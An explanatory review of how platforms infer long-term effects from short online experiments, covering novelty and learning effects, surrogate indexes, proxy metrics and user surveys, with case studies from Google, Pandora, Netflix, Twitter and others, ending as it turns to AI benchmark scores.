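*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarizes what large platforms have learned about predicting long-term effects from short tests. It draws on a one-day workshop where 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities discussed and revised a list of draft claims. The standard task is to use seven days of clicks, likes and return visits to predict how a new ranking algorithm will affect the number of daily users in six months. Tests typically last from three days to three months, depending on how often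 people use the service. Large platforms run at least 10,000 tests a year on a limited pool of users, so very few tests can run for six months.

### Why effects change over time

A novelty effect is a response that is large at first because the change is new, and then fades. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 2015 report from Pinterest. Adding badges, which alert users to something new, raised the number of daily users by 7% at first, but the gain later shrank to 2.5%.

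The opposite happens when users are slow to adapt, which experimenters call a primacy effect. If a shop moves its search filters, regular customers may look for them in the old place for a week. A short test then understates how good the new layout is.

Learned effects build up as people draw conclusions from experience. For example, someone who has clicked on several useless adverts pays less attention to the next one. One of the platforms at the workshop discards the first few days of every test to avoid novelty effects, but this doesn't help with learned effects, which have hardly begun by then.

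A simple curve describes how an effect with a learned part develops:

effect after *t* weeks = immediate effect + learned effect × (1 − e^(−*t*/*k*))

Here *k* sets how slowly people learn. Suppose that showing more adverts raises revenue by 5% at once, that people's growing indifference to adverts eventually costs 8%, and that *k* is six weeks. The measured effect is +3.8% after one week, +2.7% after two and −1.9% after twelve, and it settles at −3%. A company that relied on a two-week test would launch a change that eventually loses money.

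Learning can be slow. According to Sigerson and colleagues, when a social media platform changes how it ranks content, the effect on the number of daily users can take about a month to reach half its final size. If the effect follows the curve above, only about 28% of it is visible after two weeks.

### How Google separated learning from the immediate response

Google's search advertising team wanted to know whether poor adverts make people less willing to click on adverts in general. The team calls this ads blindness, and the reverse, in which good adverts make people more willing to click, ads sightedness. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains why the effect can't be measured by running a test for months and watching whether the gap between the groups changes. The learned change in willingness to click is often much smaller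 than the immediate effect of the adverts, which itself varies with the season and with other changes to the system. If the gap in clicks shrinks from 20% in October to 17% in December, Christmas shopping could explain it as easily as learning.

One way to measure lasting effects on users is a post-period, in which both groups use the same system again after the test. Any remaining difference in their behaviour must come from what they experienced during the test. But the result is available only after the test has ended, which can take months.

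Their second solution gives results during the test. Every day, Google randomly picks some users who normally see the old system and gives them the new one for that day only. The team compares them with users who have had the new system since the test began. The invented figures below describe one day, two months into a test.

| System today | System in the previous two months | Advert clicks per 1,000 searches |
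|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 100 |
| New | Old | 120 |
| New | New | 111 |

The immediate effect is 20 more clicks (120 − 100), and the learned effect is 9 fewer (111 − 120). The season can't explain the loss, because both groups used the same system on the same day.

Hohnhold and colleagues followed ten changes to the number and ranking of adverts. In each case, people's willingness to click moved towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve, and one learning rate fitted all ten. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, attribute the change to the quality of the adverts people had seen or clicked on, meaning how relevant each advert was and how good the page behind it was. Google then halved the number of adverts on its mobile search pages over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues describe as good for both users and the business.

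The experiments tracked browsers by their cookies, so the results could merely reflect something odd about people who keep cookies for months. Hohnhold and colleagues reply convincingly that such an error would be unlikely to correlate with the quality of the adverts. Their model for predicting learned effects from short-term measures has weaker support. Each data point took about three months to collect, so they had few, and several came from similar changes. The model also leaves out changes to the page design, whose effects were much harder to predict.

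A post-period can also show that people learned little. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020) describes an experiment on Spotify that had large effects on how many podcasts people followed and how varied those podcasts were. After the experiment ended, the effects shrank quickly, and some vanished. This is evidence against a lasting change of habit, but it doesn't show whether the effects would have faded if the treatment had continued, which a company considering a permanent launch needs to know.

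### An effect that grew for a year

The music service Pandora ran one of the longest published experiments of this kind. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) analyses about 35 million listeners over 21 months, from June 2014 to April 2016. Nine groups had three, four or six advertising breaks per hour, with an average of one, one and a half or two adverts per break. Pandora could not always fill the breaks, so the group with the most adverts heard only 84% more than the group with the fewest.

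In the last month of the experiment, each additional advert per hour reduced listening time by 2.1%. The effect grew slowly and took 12 to 15 months to mostly level off. A 1% increase in adverts reduced listening by about 0.02% at the start and 0.07% by the end. A test of a month or two would have shown that more adverts reduce listening, but would have measured only about a third of the eventual reduction.

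Shorter listening sessions accounted for only 18% of the lost time. Another 42% came from active listeners using Pandora on fewer days, and 40% from people who didn't listen in the last month. This helps explain why the effect took so long to appear. An irritated listener may finish today's session but return less often, and people who stop listening add to the losses month after month.

### What the platforms agree on

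Most experts at the workshop thought that the effect measured in a short test usually has the same direction as the long-term effect but often differs in size. They disagreed about how often novelty effects change a decision.

Sigerson and colleagues summarise several published experiments whose results reversed. They also cite a 2012 paper by Microsoft researchers, who "could not find a single experiment" in which a significant result in one direction later became significant in the other. That definition of a reversal is strict, because it excludes every test in which either result was too noisy to be significant.

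| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube ranked "trashy" or tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time higher than in the comparison group after three months |
| Facebook removed some quality signals from its ranking for a random group | More activity after one month, with about 0.4% more posts shown | Less activity after two years |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Less time spent | More time spent after a year |
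| Bing deliberately made its search results worse | More effort spent rewording queries | People came back less often |

All four experiments changed the quality or relevance of what people saw. At Facebook, the signals against clickbait and against pages built mainly to show adverts made the biggest difference. People click on a sensational headline today but may take months to conclude that the site wastes their time. Experts at the workshop named three areas where reversals are more common: quality and relevance, games that get more money from players and then lose them, and some pricing tests.

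The rarity of reversals is therefore less reassuring than it sounds for a team that works on search or recommendations. Most changes on a large platform probably have little to do with quality, but a ranking team mainly works to improve quality and relevance. A two-week rule would have rejected YouTube's change and Facebook's notification change, and it would have favoured removing Facebook's quality signals.

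In the Bing test, as in Smith and Kantor's laboratory study, worse results led people to type more queries. A company that counted queries as a sign of success would therefore have misread the test from the first day, and running it longer would not have corrected the mistake.

The experts also agreed that the short-run version of the target metric is often hard to beat as a proxy. If the target is the number of daily users in six months, the proxy is the effect on daily users in the first week, perhaps multiplied by a conversion factor. Sigerson and colleagues call this an autosurrogate. They note that the experts mostly judged it by whether it leads to the same decision as the long-term result, which is easier than predicting the size of the long-term effect. At Pandora, for example, the first month's listening time would have led to the same decision but given the wrong effect size.

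An autosurrogate works poorly when the target event is rare, like booking a holiday, or when the target metric has no short-run version, like monthly users, which a one-week test can't count. It can also fail when revenue and engagement move in opposite directions, as in the example with more adverts.

### The surrogate index

A surrogate index predicts the long-term outcome from several short-term measures. Building and using one takes three steps:

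1. In historical data, fit a model that predicts the long-term outcome from what each person did early on.
2. In the new experiment, apply the model to each person's early behaviour.
3. Subtract the average prediction in the control group from the average prediction in the group with the new system.

For example, historical data might give this formula for a music site:

visits in month six = 2 + 1.5 × active days in the first two weeks + 0.5 × songs saved

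Suppose the new system raises the average number of active days from 6.0 to 6.1 and lowers the number of saved songs from 3.0 to 2.9. The predicted long-term effect is 1.5 × 0.1 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.1 more visits per person.

The reasoning behind the index is short. Call the early measures *S* and the model's prediction *h*(*S*). If people with the same *S* have the same average long-term outcome whichever system they use, and that average is *h*(*S*), then the two groups can differ in the long run only because they differ in *S*. The difference between their average predictions is then the long-term effect. Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Many Hands Make Light Work*, state the two assumptions involved:

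- Surrogacy: among people with the same early behaviour, the long-term outcome does not depend on which system they had.
- Comparability: the link between early behaviour and the long-term outcome is the same in the historical data as in the new experiment.

Clickbait can make the index predict an effect with the wrong sign. In the example below, people who click more in the historical data also return more, mainly because keen users do both. A new ranker then promotes sensational headlines.

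| Average per user | Old ranker | New ranker |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 10 | 12 |
| Clicks after which the reader stayed on the page | 8 | 7 |
| Return visits predicted from all clicks (4 + 0.5 × clicks) | 9 | 10 |
| Return visits predicted from clicks where the reader stayed (1 + such clicks) | 9 | 8 |
| Actual return visits | 9 | 8 |

The index based on all clicks predicts one more visit, but people make one fewer. Surrogacy fails because ten clicks on the new ranker leave people more disappointed than ten clicks on the old one. An index that includes disappointment correctly predicts the drop in this case. In practice, a team can't be sure that its measures capture every way a change affects people.

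Permanent changes are also difficult to evaluate because they keep affecting users after the early measurements end. The adverts a Pandora listener hears in month ten affect listening in month eleven, and measurements from the first two weeks can't fully account for that. Strictly speaking, surrogacy then fails, though the index may still be a decent approximation.

Sigerson and colleagues also warn that the index can look more precise than it is. Predictions vary less from person to person than real outcomes do, which makes the standard error smaller. Suppose the index gives an effect of 0.3 with a standard error of 0.1, but wrong assumptions have raised that estimate by 0.4. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.5, while the true effect is −0.1. Adding users would narrow the interval but not remove this bias.

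### Tests of the index

Netflix published the largest direct test. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, took 1,098 new versions from 200 tests of personalisation algorithms. For each version, they compared the measured effect over 63 days with a prediction from the first 14 days. Their index used only the daily values of the target metric itself:

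predicted daily average over 63 days = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × day 1 + … + *b*₁₄ × day 14

The prediction and the 63-day measurement led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. But about 79% of the 63-day results were not significant, so always answering "no significant effect" would have been right about 79% of the time without any data. The first 14 days also make up 22% of the 63-day average, so some of the agreement comes from shared data.

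The results for launches are more informative. The index identified 65% of the versions with a significant gain over 63 days, and 79% of the versions it selected for launch had such a gain. At those rates, for every 100 versions with a significant gain, a team using the index would launch 65 of them and about 17 others. None of the versions it selected did significant harm over the 63 days.

Zhang and colleagues argue that running more tests makes up for the gains that short tests miss. A company that finds 65% of its winners needs about 1.5 times as many tests for the same total gain, and two-week tests leave room for up to four times as many. The argument holds if the company has enough good ideas and additional tests cost little. It is a good case for short tests of Netflix's personalisation algorithms. But a comparison that stops at 63 days would have missed much of the effect at Pandora.

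Hartog and colleagues tested the assumptions behind the index with 196 experiments at DoorDash, a food delivery company. If both assumptions hold and the relationships are linear, the effect of a change should develop from the first 20 days to day 55 in the same way as the control group's average. If an average of 10 early orders normally becomes 7 later, an early gain of 1 order should become 0.7. The two patterns differed (p = 0.00002). They could not test the index itself, because it needs data on individual users and they had only group averages. Their result is still strong evidence that at least one of the assumptions fails at DoorDash, but it doesn't show how many decisions this would change.

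Pandora's experiment shows that ordinary user data can be badly misleading. Goli and colleagues tried to estimate the effect of adverts without using the experiment, from data on the 18 million listeners in the control group, some of whom happened to hear more adverts than others.

| Method | Estimated change in listening time per additional advert per hour |
|---|---|
| Experiment | −2.1% |
| Simple comparison of listeners | −3.5% |
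| The same, adjusted for age, postcode and earlier behaviour | −6.3% |
| Comparison based on advertisers' demand for each age group and region | −11.5% |

The more sophisticated methods did worse. One likely reason is that advertisers limit how often one person hears the same advert. People who listen all day use up the available adverts and then hear fewer per hour, so fewer adverts appear to cause more listening. In the ordinary data, more adverts also appeared to reduce paid subscriptions, which remove the adverts, but in the experiment each additional advert per hour raised the share of subscribers by 0.14 percentage points.

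These methods relate listening to the number of adverts and don't predict later behaviour from earlier behaviour, so none of them is a surrogate index. But a surrogate index built from ordinary data has a similar weakness. People with more free time are more active both this week and in six months. A new feature can make everyone more active this week without giving them more free time, so the index may overestimate the feature's effect on activity in six months.

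### Learning from past experiments

To avoid this problem, a company can plot the long-term effect of each past experiment against its effect on a short-term proxy metric and fit a line. Most experts at the workshop preferred experiments to ordinary user data for this purpose, but the simple version of the method is also biased.

The trouble is that both effects are estimates from the same people. If one group happens to contain more keen users, it will click more and also stay longer, even if the change did nothing. With many experiments, the slope of the fitted line approaches

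slope = (covariance of true effects + covariance of errors) / (variance of true proxy effects + variance of proxy errors)

Suppose that raising clicks slightly harms retention, so the true effects on the two metrics have a covariance of −0.2, and the true effects on clicks have a variance of 1. The correct slope of retention on clicks is then −0.2. If the errors on clicks also have a variance of 1, and the errors on the two metrics have a covariance of 0.6, the fitted slope is (−0.2 + 0.6)/(1 + 1) = +0.2. The company would wrongly conclude that raising clicks improves retention, and running more experiments of the same size would make it more confident in that conclusion.

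Larger experiments reduce the problem by shrinking the errors. With ten times as many users in each, the slope becomes (−0.2 + 0.06)/(1 + 0.1) ≈ −0.13. Another remedy is to split each experiment's users at random into two halves, and measure the effect on clicks in one half and the effect on retention in the other. This removes the covariance between the errors. The fitted slope in the example is then about −0.07, which has the right sign but is too close to zero because each half is noisier. Dividing by the covariance between the two halves' effects on clicks, instead of the variance of those effects in one half, gives the correct −0.2.

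A company can check for this bias by shuffling the group labels in its old data, so that no true effects remain. If the fitted line still slopes upwards, the slope comes from the errors.

Hartog and colleagues designed a method that uses past experiments to avoid the assumptions of the surrogate index. To predict a new test's effect on day 55, it finds earlier experiments whose effects followed a similar course from day 6 to day 19 and fits a line to them. On successive batches of 50 later experiments, the method was more accurate than methods that predict each group's average and then subtract. However, its theory assumes experiments so large that random errors don't matter. The researchers also checked the predictions against effects measured on the same users, so shared errors may have made the predictions look more accurate than they were.

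Another approach is to judge launch rules directly by their results. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how Netflix estimated what several rules would have gained over 123 past tests, mostly of changes like better recommendations. A new proxy metric did better than the one in use, and Netflix adopted it. If a team picks winners and measures their gains on the same data, lucky results inflate the total, so it should pick winners on one part of the data and measure their gains on another.

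Sometimes a company can measure the target within the test, but only with a lot of noise. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, proposes a weighted average for this case:

decision metric = *a* × effect on the proxy + (1 − *a*) × effect on the target

The best value of *a* falls as the experiment grows, because a large test can measure the target well enough without the proxy. Under the settings of one of Chou's simulations, the formula gives the proxy 93% of the weight with 1,000 users per group and 11% with 20,000. Effects on the proxy vary ten times as widely as effects on the target in that simulation, so even an 11% weight matters. A better proxy also makes it more attractive for a company to divide its users among many small tests than among a few large ones.

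### When a proxy becomes the target

A proxy that worked in the past can stop working when a team starts to optimise it. Sigerson and colleagues report an example from the workshop. Suppose that in past tests, a 1% rise in activity on day 7 went with a 0.5% rise on day 60, because both came from a better product. A team now sends everyone a notification on day 7, and activity that day rises by 4%. Based on the past tests, the team would predict a 2% gain on day 60. But the notification didn't make the product better, and some people may have switched notifications off.

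The formula was correct for the changes it came from, but it failed when the team found a way to raise the proxy without whatever had caused the long-term gain. Most of the experts therefore thought that a surrogate index works only for the kind of change it was built on. An index built from tests of notifications may be badly wrong about ranking changes, and it can go out of date even for notifications as they change.

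Pinterest chose a proxy that is harder to inflate with clicks that don't reflect interest. Jiang, Ordorica and colleagues (2025) found in *Save, Revisit, Retain* that people who returned sooner to images they had saved were active on more days in the following month. They point out that the cause may run the other way, since active users would naturally return sooner. They nevertheless changed the formula that ranks recommendations to include the predicted chance that a person would save an image and revisit it. A revisit counted if the person saw the image again on the day they saved it or tapped on it within a week. Later views without a tap didn't count, because a tap is a clearer sign of interest than scrolling past an image.

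Pinterest then tested the new ranking on 24 million users for two months, and the number of active users rose by 0.1%. This is better evidence than the correlation because the test measured activity itself. It supports using revisits in this ranking formula, though it doesn't show that any increase in revisits would help. Pinterest could probably raise revisits quickly by reminding people of their saved images, but this result would not justify doing so.

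A proxy can also be right on average but wrong for some users. More viewing might be a good sign in new users but reflect aimless browsing in others. In *PROXIMA*, Amudala (2026) looked for such cases in 30 simulated tests based on data from a video app. Early engagement moved in the same direction as the long-term effect in 97% of the tests, but in 68% of the results for separate groups of users, it moved in the opposite direction to the overall long-term effect.

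Neither figure is strong evidence. The long-term effect was positive in 29 of the 30 tests, so launching everything would also have been right 97% of the time. The 68% comes from comparing one group's early result with everyone's long-term result, and a group may really have differed from the rest. Showing that a proxy is wrong about new users requires comparing it with the long-term outcome for new users.

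### Which experiments run for months

All the evidence on long-term effects comes from experiments that teams chose to continue, and that choice is far from random. Sigerson and colleagues report that teams usually end ordinary tests early if the effect is very large in either direction. Companies tend to reserve long tests for their most important changes, and sometimes continue a test because an expert expects an effect the metrics don't yet show.

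This can especially hide changes that look bad at first but later prove beneficial. Suppose a company makes 1,000 changes, of which 500 look good after two weeks and 500 look bad. Later, 10 of the good ones turn out to be harmful and 50 of the bad ones turn out to be beneficial, so 6% reverse. If the company continues testing 100 of the changes that look good and only 10 of those that look bad, it will see on average two reversals from good to bad and one from bad to good, or 2.7% of its long tests. It will also believe that reversals mostly go from good to bad, when five out of six go the other way. YouTube and Facebook discovered their late gains only because they kept testing changes that had begun with a loss.

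Publication probably biases the evidence in the other direction. The experts at the workshop thought that published work exaggerates how often effects reverse, because a reversal makes a better story. Nobody knows which of the two biases is larger, and Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce. The best remedy would be to pick ordinary tests at random after two weeks, including some that look mildly harmful, and keep them running for six months. This would cost money and give some users a worse service, but even a few dozen such tests would give a less biased estimate of how often effects reverse than a larger set that teams picked for other reasons.

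The results of long experiments can be hard to interpret. Some experiments keep a small group of users on an old version while everyone else receives one improvement after another. After a year, the difference between the groups reflects dozens of changes, and it is hard to tell how much each contributed. A ranker that learns from its users also changes during the test, even if engineers don't modify it.

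The people in a test may differ from those the company will serve later. A one-week test includes almost everyone who visits daily but only about a quarter of those who visit once a month, if their visits are spread evenly. If frequent visitors like a change and occasional ones don't, the short test will overestimate the benefit. A longer test includes more occasional visitors, but it can't include people who join after it ends.

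## User surveys compared with clicks and time spent

A long experiment can show a lasting increase in how much people use a service, but not that they get more out of it. A bug in a Bing experiment once gave some users very poor search results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) explains that users had to search again to finish the same task, and that they clicked on more adverts because these looked relatively good beside the search results.

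Two of Bing's main long-term goals were its share of all web searches and its revenue per search. Judged by queries and revenue alone, the bug was a success. To find a better criterion, Kohavi and colleagues split the number of queries into three factors:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. An experiment fixes the number of users in each group, so only the other two factors can change. The figures below are invented.

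| | Sessions per user | Queries per session | Queries per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal results | 10 | 2.0 | 20 |
| Poor results | 9.5 | 2.4 | 22.8 |

Queries per user rise by 14%, although people come back less often. Bing therefore made sessions per user a key part of its criterion for judging experiments. Queries per session should fall, because a good search engine answers quickly. But they also fall when people give up, so Kohavi and colleagues want fewer queries only if people still complete their task. It is hard to tell from a log whether they did.

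Sessions per user is probably the better measure, since people also came back less often when Bing deliberately made its results worse. But it is still a count of behaviour, and a company has to survey people to check the assumption that satisfied people return more often.

### How use can rise while benefit falls

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan compare online platforms to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing that a guest has emptied it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may wish the host would take the bowl away. Their mathematical model gives each user two sets of preferences, one impulsive and one considered, and measures the user's benefit only by the considered set.

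For a feed of short videos, the model needs four quantities:

- *v* is the average value of a video while the person still wants to watch.
- *W* is the value of spending the same time on something else.
- *q* is the chance, after each video, that the person still wants more.
- *p* is the chance that a video appeals to impulse, so that the person goes on to the next one without deciding to.

At first, the person watches videos they want to see. This part of the session lasts 1/(1 − *q*) videos on average, and each brings a net benefit of *v* − *W*. Once the person has had enough, impulse can still keep them watching for another *p*/(1 − *p*) videos on average. These have no value to the person and cost *W* each in lost time. Adding the two parts gives

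videos per session = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

net benefit per session = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *W* × *p*/(1 − *p*)

Raising *p* therefore makes sessions longer and reduces their benefit. The table shows some results for *v* = 3 and *W* = 1.

| Content | *q* | *p* | Videos per session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Holds interest for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
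| Hard to stop watching | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| Harder to stop watching | 0.8 | 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| Almost impossible to stop watching | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

A company that only counts videos can hardly distinguish content that holds people's interest (10 videos) from content that is hard to stop watching (9 videos), although the first doubles the benefit and the second cuts it by 40%. In the last row, a session would last 24 videos and leave the person worse off by 9, so the person stops opening the app. A company that keeps raising *p* would see sessions lengthen until users suddenly left. This can happen even if the company wants only to benefit its users, because it can't observe the benefit.

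Use can also rise because content takes longer to give people what they came for, for example when they watch a series of instructional videos but one short video would have been enough. Bing's bug had a similar effect. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising use nearly maximises the benefit to users if no content is very hard to stop watching and all of it is about equally valuable.

The model also supports Bing's preference for counting sessions. In the model, people decide whether to open an app based on their considered preferences, so how often they visit is better evidence of benefit than how long they stay. This argument is weaker for people who open an app out of habit.

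Even a small survey could show a company which kind of content it has. With *q* = 0.8 and *p* = 0.9, the formulas imply an average net benefit of 3.7 for sessions of 10 videos, 0.7 for 20 videos and −5.7 for 30. If satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, the content is probably valuable but hard to stop watching. The company can also ask people how long they wanted to stay and compare that with how long they stayed.

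### Twitter users' ratings of their own feeds

The model proves that use and benefit can diverge, but not that they do on real services. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested this on Twitter in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by how likely the user was to engage with them, for example by replying, retweeting or lingering for at least two minutes.

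In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts they followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it. The table gives the difference between the algorithm's tweets and the chronological ones, in standard deviations. All the differences are statistically significant.

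| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweets | +0.47 |
| Hostility to political opponents in political tweets | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the opposing political side | −0.17 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with this algorithm than with a chronological feed. Participants rated the tweets it chose only slightly higher overall, and they rated the political ones lower. The study is good evidence that, for political tweets, engagement ranking conflicts with what users say they want, and an increase in time spent would hide that conflict. It doesn't support the broader claim that engagement ranking shows people what they don't want.

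Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets that person had rated highest, out of the roughly 20 collected. It contained less anger, sadness and partisanship, and more happiness, than the algorithm's feed. But it was less partisan almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Asking people what they want may therefore give them a more one-sided feed. Milli and colleagues largely avoided this by choosing the less hostile tweets when ratings were tied.

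This trade-off could be different on a live service, which can choose from far more than 20 tweets. The algorithm had picked about half of the tweets in the study for engagement, so there may have been few polite ones from the other side. A live service would also have to predict people's ratings, whereas the researchers already had them. The participants were younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats.

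### Ranking by predicted survey answers

Many platforms use surveys in ranking. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, report on a workshop with 18 experts. Five of the seven platforms represented were asking users about individual posts, for instance whether a post was worth their time. Since few people answer, platforms train models on the answers to predict how other users would respond.

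At one platform, predictions of users' survey answers typically had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the actual answers, so they explained about 4% of the variation. A prediction this weak is little help in judging one person's reaction to one post, but a small advantage can add up over millions of recommendations.

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey that asks randomly chosen viewers to rate, from 1 to 5, how well a short video matches their interests. Meta had previously used simple rules to infer people's interests. When these rules identified a video as a good match, viewers agreed only 48.3% of the time. A model trained on survey answers raised this to 63.2%. In an A/B test with over 10 million users, adding the model's predictions to the ranking increased high ratings by 5.4% and engagement by 5.2%, and reduced low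 ratings by 6.8%.

The Chinese video app Kuaishou shows users the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" with three possible answers: satisfied, dissatisfied and uncertain. In *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) trained Kuaishou's ranker on the answers. Because there were few answers, data on clicks and watch time would outweigh them, so the team gave the survey its own part of the model, then trained the main ranker to match how that part ordered pairs of videos. A seven-day A/B test compared the new ranker with the existing one in two settings.

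| Outcome | Setting 1 | Setting 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "Satisfied" answers | +0.93% | +0.53% |
| "Dissatisfied" answers | −0.65% | −1.13% |
| Watch time | +0.56% | +0.46% |
| Seven-day retention measure | +0.04% | +0.04% |

The rise in satisfied answers is unsurprising, since the team trained the ranker on answers to the same question. The gains in watch time and retention are more informative, because they show that a ranker can raise stated satisfaction without reducing use. However, seven days is too short to show that the gains last. Publication bias probably also makes satisfaction and use appear to rise together more often than they do.

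In 2024, Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that ranking by survey answers improves retention. Several platforms had found that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, but that other models did not. The results depended on the survey's wording and on how the platform defined retention. The tests at Meta and Kuaishou have since provided some public evidence, but all of it comes from the companies themselves.

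Instead of asking users, platforms can score the quality of each post, for example with paid raters or a model that detects clickbait. Most platforms sacrifice some engagement for quality, and the experts generally believed that this increases retention, sometimes after a delay. Many had found that posts with high predicted engagement tend to have lower quality.

The relationship between engagement and quality is hard to measure from the posts that users see. If a feed favours both, a post with low predicted engagement appears only if its quality is high. Among the posts shown, engagement and quality would look negatively related even if they were unrelated overall. Platforms have also found that who engages can indicate quality. At Facebook, comments that attracted people of different political views tended to be much better than those that attracted only one side.

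### Who answers and what they mean

Kuaishou shows its survey question on about 0.5% of video views, and users click on the survey in fewer than 2% of those cases, so fewer than one view in 10,000 gets an answer. The question appears only after seven seconds or half of the video, so it misses people who swipe away at once, who are probably among the least satisfied.

Viewers who answer a survey are not a random sample, even if the company picks whom to ask at random. Suppose 80% of 10,000 viewers are satisfied, and that 1% of satisfied viewers and 4% of dissatisfied ones answer. The company gets 80 answers from each group and concludes that only half of its viewers are satisfied. If a better ranker raises true satisfaction to 85%, the survey result rises from 50% to 59%, which is the right direction but nearly double the true gain.

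Meta gives more weight to answers from the kinds of people who rarely respond. This corrects the error if willingness to answer depends on things Meta knows, such as how often someone uses the app, but not if it depends on satisfaction itself, as in the example above. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) measures the bias in behavioural signals using Kuaishou's survey answers as an approximation of true satisfaction, so any bias in who answers would distort that measurement too.

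Getting people to answer longer surveys is even harder. POPROX, a news recommender for research, sends its readers weekly surveys, kept short by asking only one question per topic. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) reports that very few readers respond and that the team is considering paying them.

The wording of a survey question also affects the results. Cunningham and colleagues report that people often answer "Does this post make you angry?" differently from "Do you think this post would make people angry?" On five-point scales, most people choose 4 or 5, which makes it hard to tell good posts from excellent ones. YouTube has therefore used a scale from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding", with only one negative option. A company can look for a question that produces the answer it wants. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company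 asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation.

Questions about a whole service avoid some of these problems, but the answers hardly respond to changes in ranking. In laboratory studies of search, large differences in quality also produced small differences in satisfaction. An internal Facebook document describes such measures as "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions". Even large changes to ranking typically move measures of general well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. Surveys about single posts are therefore more useful for choosing a ranker, although they don't measure how a service affects someone's life.

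### The case for trusting behaviour

Economists have traditionally trusted what people do over what they say. People have to give up time to watch a video, but they can tell a survey they want serious journalism without ever opening an article. They may also give the answer they think the researcher wants. Another advantage of behavioural data is that they cover nearly everyone, including people who ignore surveys.

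Long experiments give some support to the view that engagement ranking does more than exploit people's impulses. Several platforms have kept a group of users on a mostly chronological feed for months or years, and these users spent substantially less time on the service and returned less often. On Twitter, they saw about 38% fewer tweets a day. In tests in 2020, mostly chronological feeds reduced time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. If engagement ranking merely exploited impulses, one might expect more of the users who had it to stay away eventually.

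In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, people keep coming back as long as a visit does them any good. A person with a net benefit of 1 still opens the app, even if different content could have given them 10. Return visits are therefore evidence only that a service is better than nothing. Kleinberg and colleagues also cite experiments in which people who stopped using social media were no less happy, and some were happier.

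The comparison with chronological feeds doesn't isolate the effect of engagement ranking either, because the normal feeds also use quality scores. In the 2020 tests, the chronological feeds increased the share of content from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. Some of the normal feeds' advantage may come from filtering out such content.

Behaviour depends on how a service presents a choice, much as survey answers depend on wording. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to turn the setting on, but 35% kept them hidden when it was on by default. Neither figure measures how many people would prefer not to see like counts.

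Some kinds of behaviour are better evidence than others. The workshop experts thought that actions requiring effort or intent, such as saving a post or writing a long comment, are generally worth more for retention than quick reactions. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) found an important exception. They asked 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) about their personal values, such as tradition or caring for others, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts.

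People's own values had an average correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but a correlation of −0.15 with the values the algorithm promoted. Posts that people liked or reposted matched their values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For posts they replied to, the correlation was −0.07 among Democrats and 0.06 among Republicans, perhaps because people often reply to posts they disagree with. Yet X's published formula gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like.

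This may explain why the algorithm promotes posts that conflict with users' values, but replies were only 6.8% of the recorded actions, and the study did not test a different formula. X could test the explanation by giving replies less weight for a random group of users, then asking them and other users how much they value the posts in their feeds.

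## AI benchmark scores compared with results in use

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring a model's answers. The score is usually the share of tasks the model gets right. MMLU, for example, has multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects. SWE-bench uses problems from real software projects, and automated tests check whether the model's change to the code solves them. A benchmark score is an offline metric because developers can compute it without users.

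People use AI benchmark scores to draw conclusions that go well beyond the tasks tested. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) break this reasoning into steps in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*. A buyer sees a high score and infers that the model has some ability, such as programming, then infers from that ability that the model will be useful at work.

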